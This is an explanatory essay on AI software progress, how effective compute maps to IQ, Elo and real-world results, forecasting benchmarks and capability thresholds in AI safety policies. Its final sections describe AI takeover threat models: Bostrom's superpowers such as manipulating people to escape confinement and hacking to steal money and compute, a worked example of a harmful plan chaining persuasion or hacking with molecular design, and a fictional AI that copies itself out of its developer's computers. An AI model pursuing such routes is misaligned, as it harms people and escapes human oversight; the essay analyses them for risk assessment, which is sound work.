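GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet both are transformers, the neural network design behind most current language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) guesses that, apart from the transformer itself, changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have brought less than a tenfold gain in total.

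Better data accounts for some of the rest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models on various combinations of training methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. The newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newer methods cut it 3.7-fold. Using both cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the 44-fold expected if the two gains multiplied.

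Some improvements also produce larger gains in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. Transformers needed about an eighth of the compute to reach a modest level of performance and a 29th to reach a higher one. The paper estimated a total software gain of 3,360-fold since 2012 by extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets. Most of that gain came from switching to transformers and balancing model size and data better. A developer that switched to transformers in 2018 and then only bought more chips would therefore have appeared to make software progress every year.

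The extrapolation is long, since none of the models in these experiments had more than 29 million parameters. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found no statistically significant change in the return to compute among recent models. But its baseline models date from late 2022 and 2023, well after the switch to transformers, so the two results are compatible.

### What a tenfold increase buys

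In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute from better software adds about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) of ability within a profession. It also allows three times as many copies of the AI, each running 1.25 times as fast. Two such increases would add 2.4 SDs and allow nine times as many copies, each running 1.6 times as fast. Putting each tenfold increase entirely into ability would add only perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 SDs, because some software improvements make a model cheaper to run or faster but no smarter. The estimate is for AIs that can already do all AI research, and Greenblatt thinks today's rate is probably lower.

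His evidence points to quite different rates:

| Evidence | SDs per tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | About 1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 in programming and mathematics contests | About 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero during training | 2 to 4 |
| Brain size and IQ in humans | 2 to 6 |

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 on a calculus exam. The gap averages 1.2 SDs over the five results he lists. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase.

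On the programming site Codeforces and the mathematics contest AIME, OpenAI's o1 did about 1 SD better than o1-preview, and o3 did about 1 SD better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Greenblatt assumed that o1 also used ten times as much as o1-preview.

The brain-size estimate starts from a weak correlation between brain size and IQ. People whose brains are 12% (one SD) larger than average have IQs about 0.3 SDs higher. Making a brain ten times as large takes about 20 steps of 12%, which gives 20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs. If a larger AI model also needs proportionally more data, ten times the compute is enough to train a model only about three times as large, and the estimate falls to 3 SDs. Greenblatt gives this estimate less weight than the results from AI models, because he expects automated AI research to roughly continue the historical trend in AI, at least at first.

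In Go, one version of AlphaGo Zero gained about 1.9 SDs while its training compute rose a little less than threefold, or around 4 SDs per tenfold increase. But timings within a single run tend to overstate the rate, and Go programs took much longer to cross the human range than 4 SDs per tenfold increase would imply. The exams and contests are the better guide because they compare finished language models, although they cover only a few skills.

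At 15 IQ points per SD, 1.2 SDs is 18 points. This assumes that an SD within a profession is about as large as one in the whole population, and Greenblatt admits to mixing the two.

A much higher guess, 50 IQ points with a range of 25 to 100, comes from comparing two curves. A person's chance of answering a typical IQ question correctly rises from 10% to 90% as IQ increases by about 50 points. Models' success rate on a typical benchmark rises from 10% to 90% as effective compute increases by about one order of magnitude. If both increases represent the same gain in ability, one order of magnitude is worth 50 points. Giving people and models the same unpublished questions would test this, but nobody seems to have done so properly.

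Results on whole IQ tests are closer to Greenblatt's figure. In Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project, which includes questions kept off the internet, AI scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026. That is 15 to 20 points a year, which is also the gain per tenfold increase in effective compute if effective compute grows tenfold a year. Supporters of the higher guess treat this as a lower limit, because a model that is very good at some questions and poor at others gains points slowly on the test overall.

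### From IQ 100 to IQ 1000

An IQ of 1000 is 900 points above the average, so the compute it would take depends heavily on the exchange rate:

| IQ points per order of magnitude | Orders of magnitude from IQ 100 to 1000 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9 |
| 50 | 18 |
| 25 | 36 |
| 18 | 50 |

At the present pace of 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, 18 orders of magnitude would take 12 to 18 years and 50 would take 33 to 50 years, but the pace probably couldn't last that long. More efficient processors could provide roughly five orders of magnitude before ordinary computing reaches a physical limit on waste heat, and better algorithms could perhaps provide five more. Even if each order of magnitude adds 50 points, so that only 18 are needed, the other eight would have to come from building and powering more computers. Data centers already use around 1% of the world's electricity, so increasing their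 use by two orders of magnitude would take all of it.

Computers powered by the Sun's entire output might have 25 orders of magnitude more computing power than all of today's AI chips. That would add 1,250 IQ points at the higher rate and 450 at the lower one. At the lower rate, reaching an IQ of 1000 in this solar system would require better algorithms to provide the equivalent of another 25 orders of magnitude.

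An IQ of 1000 may also mean nothing. IQ ranks people against each other, and the highest possible rank corresponds to an IQ of about 195. One could extend the scale by using the difficulty of questions instead of rank, as item response theory does. But the two kinds of scale are known to agree only between about 70 and 145, a 75-point range, and 1000 is 855 points above it. There are also no people at that level on whom to test how difficult a question is. An AI's abilities might also be so uneven that it would score 500 in mathematics and 200 in geology, and a single IQ would then describe neither ability.

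An IQ of 1000 could still have a meaning in contests. Ten minds could have IQs of 100, 200 and so on up to 1000, with each reliably beating the one below it. Ranking the top minds this way doesn't require human test-takers, but it does require a contest in which ten levels of skill are possible.

### Elo points per tenfold increase

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing tokens and try to connect opposite sides of the board. Starting from random play, every tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points until the networks reached perfect play, where the gains ended. A 500-point gap means odds of about 18 to 1 in favor of the stronger version.

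A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. The win rate would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. A player with two draws against an opponent's one would have a two in three chance of holding the highest number.

More compute did not improve a program that already played perfectly. Each step up in board size, from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, raised the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold, so a tenfold increase could add 500 points on a large board and none on a small one. Neumann and Gros found the same straight line up to optimal play in Connect Four and Pentago (*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, 2022).

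More training compute can also reduce the compute a program needs during a game. In Jones's experiments, a program trained with ten times the compute played equally well using about a fifteenth as much during the game.

### Is the logarithmic curve an artifact?

The guess of 50 IQ points depends on benchmark scores following similar S-curves when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute. One objection is that benchmark designers create this pattern by choosing questions that are too hard for current models, but not hopelessly so. If so, the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving.

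The reply is that the logarithmic scale gives the simplest description, because on it the curves are symmetrical and about equally wide. On an ordinary scale they would be lopsided, and later ones would be far wider than earlier ones. That is a fair reason to prefer the logarithm, but it doesn't explain why the curves are equally wide. If designers aim for benchmarks that last about a year, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, every curve will be about one order of magnitude wide. The 50 points come from that width, so the objection weakens the guess.

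Hex is better evidence for the logarithm, since nobody adjusted its rules to keep up with AI. There is also a theoretical argument. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider a model that has to get T tokens right in a row, with an error per token that shrinks as a power of compute C:

accuracy = e^(−A · T · C^(−α))

Here A and α are constants. The formula gives an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of C, regardless of who wrote the questions. With a standard value of α, halving the errors takes about 90 times the training compute. Going from 10% to 90% accuracy would take nearly nine orders of magnitude more compute, whereas benchmarks usually take one. The formula therefore supports the logarithmic scale but not the 50-point figure.

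The formula also implies that ten times the compute removes about 30% of the errors. Two tenfold increases would take a model from 99% accuracy to 99.3% and then to 99.5%, so its progress would seem to slow. But on tasks made up of many steps that must all succeed, the length of task it could complete would grow by about 43% with each tenfold increase. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that whether a gap in compute leads to a lasting gap in capability can depend on the choice of measure.

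### The effective FLOP gap

Compute can also measure the gap between a partly useful AI and a fully capable one. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines the effective FLOP gap as how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than one that can readily perform 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. An AI can readily perform a task if organizations that made it a priority could profitably put the AI to work on it within a year. Davidson's best guess for the gap was four orders of magnitude, and he considered anything from one to eight plausible.

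| Evidence | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Two more jumps like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, each about 300-fold | About 5 |
| A brain ten times as large, supposedly worth 120 IQ points | 1 to 2 |
| Training on month-long tasks instead of ten-second ones | More than 5 |
| The trouble of automating only part of a job | Smaller than otherwise |

The low estimate from brains assumes that intelligence varies along a single dimension. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson explains that the gap could be wider because AI has big advantages in some tasks, such as those that reward memorizing a great deal, and may manage 20% of tasks long before it can do the rest. The uneven results of today's models fit this argument better than they fit the brain comparison.

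Effective compute has grown faster than he assumed. He expected it to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year without help from AI, so that crossing the gap would take eight years. At 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, it would take about three to four years.

AI may also need less compute to do 20% of tasks, the starting point of the gap, than he assumed. In his central scenario, that level required 7.5 orders of magnitude more compute than the largest training run at the time. At the growth rates above, the largest runs have grown by only about 3.5 to 5 orders of magnitude since June 2023, yet Claude Fable 5.2 already completes 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. This result is suggestive, though those projects are not a representative sample of the economy. If the 20% level does need less compute, and the requirement for doing all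 tasks has not fallen as well, the gap is wider than four orders of magnitude.

### When no amount of the old compute would be enough

The size of an efficiency gain depends on which older method it is measured against. Gundlach and colleagues study a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same efficient design, known as a mixture of experts. The efficiency advantage of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twofold relative to ordinary transformers.

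A new method may also do something that the old one could not do with any amount of compute. A model that accepts only text can't describe a photograph, no matter how long it is trained. The efficiency gain from adding vision is infinite for that task, so effective compute can't usefully measure the improvement.

Less extreme cases can produce enormous numbers. Suppose that under a new method, each doubling of compute improves a model as much as a thousandfold increase does today. A hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings, so the resulting improvement would count as two orders of magnitude of compute under the new method and about 20 under today's.

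Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a known level of capability. But Epoch AI notes that it doesn't let a developer surpass the best existing model with the same budget. Effective compute therefore appears to rise while the highest available capability stays the same.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to a similar shortcut in economic models of AI research, which treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Under these models, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead separately measures how much work an AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform and what share of research tasks it can perform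 at all. A tenfold gain in work per unit of compute could be like having ten times as many students, none of whom can do Radford's research.

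## Why do equal gains in intelligence not bring equal gains in results?

The same gain in intelligence may take an AI from failing most jobs in one field to completing them, yet make no visible difference in another field. The effect depends on how hard the jobs are, how many steps they take, whether anyone can check the answers, and how much of the result comes from thinking.

### A gain matters most near a task's difficulty

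On a single task, the chance of success follows the S-curve of item response theory. Suppose an AI improves enough to multiply its odds of success by ten on every task:

| Chance before | Chance after | Percentage points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 53% | 43 |
| 24% | 76% | 52 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.1 |

The same improvement adds 52 points on a task of the right difficulty and less than one point on tasks that are much easier or much harder. Its effect on total output therefore depends on how many valuable tasks are close to the AI's current ability. Nobody knows how the tasks that no person can do are distributed by difficulty.

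### Small gains multiply over many steps

If a job has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any mistake ruins the job, the chance of success is p^n. An AI that gets 90% of steps right completes 12% of 20-step jobs. One that gets 99% right completes 82%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to give the number of steps H at which the chance of success falls to s:

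H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success on 20 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 6,931 |

Each improvement in accuracy is a tenth as large as the one before, but makes the manageable job about ten times as long.

Real models don't have a constant accuracy per step. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes on later ones, so some errors cause others. This didn't happen with models that reasoned before answering. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100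 steps in one turn.

### Does the failure rate change during a task?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with task length measured by how long a human would take. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord withdrew the idea in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls during a task, and falls faster for people than for AI. If so, agents complete very long tasks more often than the half-life predicts, and people complete them more often than agents do.

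*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that time-horizon curves can't establish whether an AI's failure rate falls as it works on a task. Suppose that on half of the tasks of every length, an AI has a 50% chance of failing in each hour, and that on the other half it never fails. It will complete 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and 56% of three-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to drop from 25% in the first hour to 17% in the second and 10% in the third, although it is constant on every task.

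Studies that measure accuracy within a run, however, suggest that p^n may be too optimistic for long jobs. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate even on the first steps, which were the same in both versions.

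It is too pessimistic for an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of checking every step, which in simplified form is

new accuracy = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)g

where g is the share of errors that the checker repairs and d is the share of correct steps that it spoils. An agent with 95% accuracy completes 60% of ten-step tasks. A checker that repairs 60% of its errors and spoils 1% of its correct steps raises this to 74%, but one that spoils 4% lowers it to 55%. A more accurate agent needs a more careful checker, because it has fewer errors to repair and more correct steps to spoil.

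### Retries help where someone can check the answer

An AI with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If the chance per attempt is 1%, the chance of at least one success rises to 63%. An improvement too small to notice on a benchmark can therefore determine whether an organization that can make many attempts solves the problem.

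But the organization also has to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested this with a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on competition mathematics problems. The model produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and for 98.44% with 10,000 attempts. When the researchers picked the final answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the largest improvement in the share of problems solved over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

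Choosing the most common answer from repeated attempts fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, extra attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) names a few areas where a computer can check answers instead, such as code with a test suite and proofs in a proof assistant. Most areas have no reliable checker, and even a test suite can pass a faulty program. The same gain in ability can therefore bring much larger results in formal mathematics than in business strategy.

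Running parallel copies of one model has the same limits as retrying, because the copies often fail on the same questions.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues reported that some skills seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. If skills really appeared this way, tests on small models would not predict what larger ones could do.

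Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring created most of these jumps. Many tests count a five-digit answer as right only if every digit is right. When a model's accuracy per digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score on such a test goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the curves for arithmetic became smooth. More than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

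Scoring doesn't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found that models did no better than chance on some tests until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

Partial credit can also be the wrong measure of results. A payment sent to an account number with one wrong digit doesn't arrive. If a clerk's software gets steadily better at copying digits, the number of payments that arrive can still rise abruptly, and that rise is what the bank's customers notice.

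### What more intelligence can't speed up

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discusses what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He writes that even a very intelligent AI would need other things to get results, including time for experiments, data, predictable systems and people's cooperation.

One reason is that faster thinking doesn't speed up physical work. If a new drug needs two years of thinking and eight years of laboratory work and trials, an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast would shorten the project from ten years to just over eight. It could save more time by thinking better, for instance by choosing a drug that works on the first try instead of the fifth. Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. A speedup of about ten times is enormous for medicine but far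 less than the AI's advantage in thinking speed. AI research has fewer delays of this kind because many of its experiments run on computers.

In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors in the initial measurements grow with time, which limits prediction. If the errors doubled every two days, measurements ten times as accurate would extend a useful forecast by about a week, and another tenfold improvement would add only one more week. Kaj Sotala accepts such limits in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, but points out that their existence doesn't show that people are already close to them.

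Some fields also provide too little feedback to learn from. Sotala cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants become real experts, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and parole officers perform poorly even with experience. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon learns whether it was right. A parole officer may wait years to find out, and never learns what a prisoner who stayed in prison would have done if released. An AI could learn from the records of thousands of parole officers at once, but it couldn't recover outcomes that nobody observed.

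Finally, many results require other people's consent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that organizations, laws and habits change only as fast as people can adapt, especially where mistakes could hurt someone, so useful inventions may take decades to spread. Amodei gives the examples of nuclear power and supersonic flight, which worked but were held back by regulation or public fear. How far an AI could talk people out of such objections depends on whether persuasion also has a limit.

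Amodei and the two sceptics agree about most of these obstacles but disagree about how long they would last. Amodei expects them to dominate at first and then weaken, as AI finds faster experiments and new ways to collect data. That is more plausible for laboratory methods than for chaotic systems or the need for human consent, since better laboratory methods don't make the weather less chaotic or help a parliament vote sooner.

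### When a small lead brings most of the reward

A chess player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should win about 64% of their games if there are no draws. That player would win a 25-game match about 93% of the time and a 101-game match 99.8% of the time. If the winner takes the whole prize, a player with a modest advantage in skill can expect to win nearly all the money over many such matches. Patents work similarly, because an inventor who finishes a week late may get nothing.

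The LessWrong essay *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that small gains in intelligence near the top of the human range bring much larger gains in results. By its account, Albert Einstein was somewhat better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, yet in 1905 alone he proposed light quanta, explained Brownian motion and introduced special relativity. His brain was built much like theirs and had no more training. A small improvement in an AI at about Einstein's level might therefore lead to many discoveries, even if the AI never tried to improve itself.

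Commenters raised several objections, including that whoever is slightly ahead of everyone else makes all the discoveries that are just within reach, wherever the frontier is. Einstein's record would then show the value of being first, but little about the absolute effect of more intelligence. Poincaré and Lorentz had worked out much of the mathematics of special relativity before him.

Another commenter suggested that evolution never selected people for abstract physics, so a small change in a brain could make an unusually large difference. Developers already train AI systems for abstract reasoning, which leaves less to gain from a small adjustment. Others attributed Einstein's success to creativity and a willingness to pursue unfashionable ideas. Nobody measured how much more intelligent Einstein was than his colleagues, so we can't use his case to calculate how steeply results rise with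 intelligence.

### What the ablest people achieve

Better evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971. Psychologists gave the SAT, a university entrance exam, to able children of about 12 or 13 and followed the high scorers for decades. The SAT is hard enough that it can separate children who would all get full marks at school. The top 1% starts at an IQ of about 135 but covers a wide range, since one person in 10,000 reaches about 156.

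*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) followed 1,586 people from the top 1% of ability for more than 25 years. Among people with the same highest degree, those with higher mathematics scores at age 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. So extra ability still made a difference well above the level needed to earn a doctorate.

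Exceptional ability in childhood did not guarantee high achievement in adulthood. In *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016) studied 259 people whom a talent search had placed in the top one in 10,000 for ability as children. By the age of 40, 37% had a doctorate and 9% held a patent.

In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Agarwal and Gaule studied participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students scored out of 42. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications in later life and 4.5% more citations. Compounded over ten points, that is 29% more publications and 55% more citations. High scorers may also have had better opportunities, so ability may not account for all of the difference.

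Research output varies far more than test scores do. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) examined the performance of 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Most of their samples fitted a power law better than a bell curve, meaning a few people produced a very large share of the total.

The physicist William Shockley offered an explanation in 1957. Publishing a paper requires several steps, such as choosing a good problem, working on it effectively, recognizing a result and writing it up. If output is the product of eight such factors, someone who is 50% better at each will produce 1.5^8, or about 26, times as much. Modest differences in ability can therefore produce much larger differences in output. But early success also attracts funding and talented colleagues, which would make results more unequal even among equally able people.

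Because Shockley's formula multiplies its eight factors, an AI that is ten times better than a person at seven of them but scores zero on the eighth would produce nothing on its own.

### Has forecasting reached a ceiling?

Narayanan and Kapoor make the testable prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be.

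Chance also makes differences in skill hard to see. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability q and a forecaster gives it probability p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecast of 70% gets an average Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), and a forecast of 60% gets 0.22. Nearly all of the second forecaster's score comes from chance, which more skill could not reduce without new information.

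*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that in October 2025 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, still had a modest lead over the best language models on the ForecastBench benchmark. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with them, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, an announcement from the organization behind the benchmark. The leading system came from Cassi AI.

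Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts dated from 2024, and the forecasters had worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. The AI systems might also have been copying prediction markets. On an earlier version of the test, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given. A forum analysis by Dominus (2026) supports the concern about copying. None of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the market prices they were given.

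The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having ten professionals answer the same new questions as the bots. For a yes-or-no question, its head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these scores for a team of bots, which for the latest season consisted of the ten best:

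| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.3 the difference is about 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from luck. As individuals, people still did slightly better, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Adding more bots didn't help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.

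In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he considered them close, though he now works with an AI forecasting company. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further, writing that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because no AI has a clear lead over a team of professionals forecasting at the same time. But AI and people could score about the same either because both have reached a ceiling or because AI is just now overtaking people. The bots gained almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026 and only one more by the summer, which is consistent with a ceiling, but one season is too little to tell. A lasting lead over both the professionals and the markets would show that people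 had not reached the limit.

Forecasts are still becoming more useful, even if their accuracy has stopped improving. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An equally accurate AI could make forecasts affordable for decisions that nobody would have paid a team to study.

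## How should capability thresholds be counted?

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a stated result first becomes achievable. Many AI companies build their safety policies around thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these as the levels at which AI would pose a severe risk and need strong new protections. An AI either has or hasn't crossed a threshold, so thresholds help people decide when to act but give little information about how far ahead of people the AI is.

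### What a threshold has to specify

"Superhuman persuasion" sounds like a threshold, but two people could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether an AI had crossed it. Suppose that an AI and some professional campaigners each talk to people who oppose a new tax:

| Persuader | Opponents won over that day | Still won over a month later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 4% |
| Average campaigner | 10% | 5% |
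| Best campaigner | 15% | 8% |

The AI is superhuman compared with the average campaigner's result on the day, but not compared with the best campaigner or with the average campaigner's result after a month.

A usable threshold states an outcome, the conditions and the required reliability. For example, a threshold could require that in ten-minute text chats with strangers who oppose the tax, the AI wins over at least 20% of them, and that they still support the tax a month later. The AI in the table clearly falls short of that. The conditions should also cover who is using the AI and what tools, time and money they have.

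A 1% success rate can be enough for a hacker who can try a thousand times unnoticed, but a robot that defuses bombs must be far more reliable.

### Beating people, helping people or getting a result

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most dangerous AI capabilities, uses three kinds of threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The lower level, High, requires a certain amount of help, equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. An AI reaches the upper level, Critical, by meeting either of two thresholds. One compares the AI with people and requires it to be a superhuman research scientist. The other requires a result, which is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that speed sustained for several months.

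A comparison with people is the easiest of the three to test early. But the result depends on which people and tests are chosen, and outscoring people may not mean much in practice, as AI's lead over every human group on science benchmarks showed.

Researchers can measure how much an AI helps people by giving it to one group and withholding it from another. The result depends on what the second group may use instead. For help with known biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. For help with novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests the best AI models of 2023.

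Suppose that 10% of novices can complete a laboratory task with 2021 tools, 20% with a 2023 model and 45% with a new model. The new model crosses a threshold of "triples the success rate" if the baseline is the 2021 tools (4.5 times) but not if it is the 2023 model (2.25 times). A fixed baseline is still better than comparing each model with the one before. If every release raised the success rate by half, no single release would cross the threshold, but after three releases the rate would be 3.4 times as high.

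Real-world results are closest to what people care about, but evidence of them may come too late. Nobody can test whether an AI enables a biological attack by letting someone carry one out, so companies test separate steps and infer the rest. Results also depend on more than the AI, since the same AI may no longer be able to break into software once companies fix their security flaws.

### Three thresholds don't make a gap three times as large

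Thresholds are points on a scale, and they need not be evenly spaced. Warming a pan of ice and butter from −5°C to 40°C melts both, crossing two thresholds in 45 degrees. Warming it from 40°C to 99°C is a bigger change but doesn't reach the next familiar threshold, the boiling point of water.

The count also depends on who writes the list. Splitting "can do a chemist's job" into an easy and a hard version adds a threshold without changing any AI. An AI that has crossed three thresholds can therefore achieve three particular results, but it isn't necessarily three times as far ahead as an AI that has crossed one.

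### When a plan needs all of them, and when one is enough

Suppose experts expect AI to cross five dangerous capability thresholds in 2027, 2028, 2030, 2034 and 2045. If doing great harm requires all five capabilities, it becomes possible in 2045. If any one of them is enough, it becomes possible in 2027. Averaging the five dates gives late 2032, which is wrong in both cases.

Probabilities can disagree just as sharply. Suppose each threshold has a 50% chance of being crossed by 2035:

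| How the five are related | Chance that all five are crossed | Chance that at least one is |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3% | 97% |
| Partly correlated | 16% | 84% |
| Always crossed together | 50% | 50% |

The middle row assumes that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each threshold has an 80% chance of being crossed if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. If the thresholds were independent, two forecasters could agree on the probability of each one, yet one could call the danger very unlikely and the other could call it nearly certain. The more strongly the thresholds are correlated, the less it matters whether a plan needs all of them or only one.

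Real plans usually mix alternatives and requirements. A plan might need either persuasion or hacking to gain access to a laboratory, and then molecular design. If these capabilities are independent, its chance is 0.75 × 0.5, or about 38%. An AI that can't do laboratory work might also hire someone who can. A forecast underestimates the likelihood of danger if it overlooks an alternative, and overestimates it if it overlooks a requirement.

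### Bostrom's six superpowers

The best-known list of such abilities comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he named six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world:

- intelligence amplification, to make itself smarter
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- social manipulation, to win human support and talk its way out of confinement
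- hacking, to steal money and computing power
- technology research, to build weapons and surveillance systems
- economic productivity, to earn money

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capability of the rest of the world. An AI that could hack better than any human might still lack the hacking superpower if the world's defenders had good AI systems of their own.

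Bostrom didn't treat the six capabilities as independent. An AI with the first could use it to acquire the other five, so crossing that one threshold might be enough. He also thought that building a machine with any of the six would probably require solving general intelligence, so they would likely arrive close together. He allowed for exceptions, such as a specialized engineering AI that was brilliant at technology research but had no other skills. Such exceptions are easier to imagine now, because today's models are far more uneven in their abilities than people, although no AI is known to have reached his threshold for any of the six.

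### Can gradual progress cross a danger line suddenly?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable, which takes over by combining abilities such as copying itself out of its developer's computers, designing viruses and persuading people. Some critics object that these abilities would have to appear suddenly, whereas AI has so far improved gradually.

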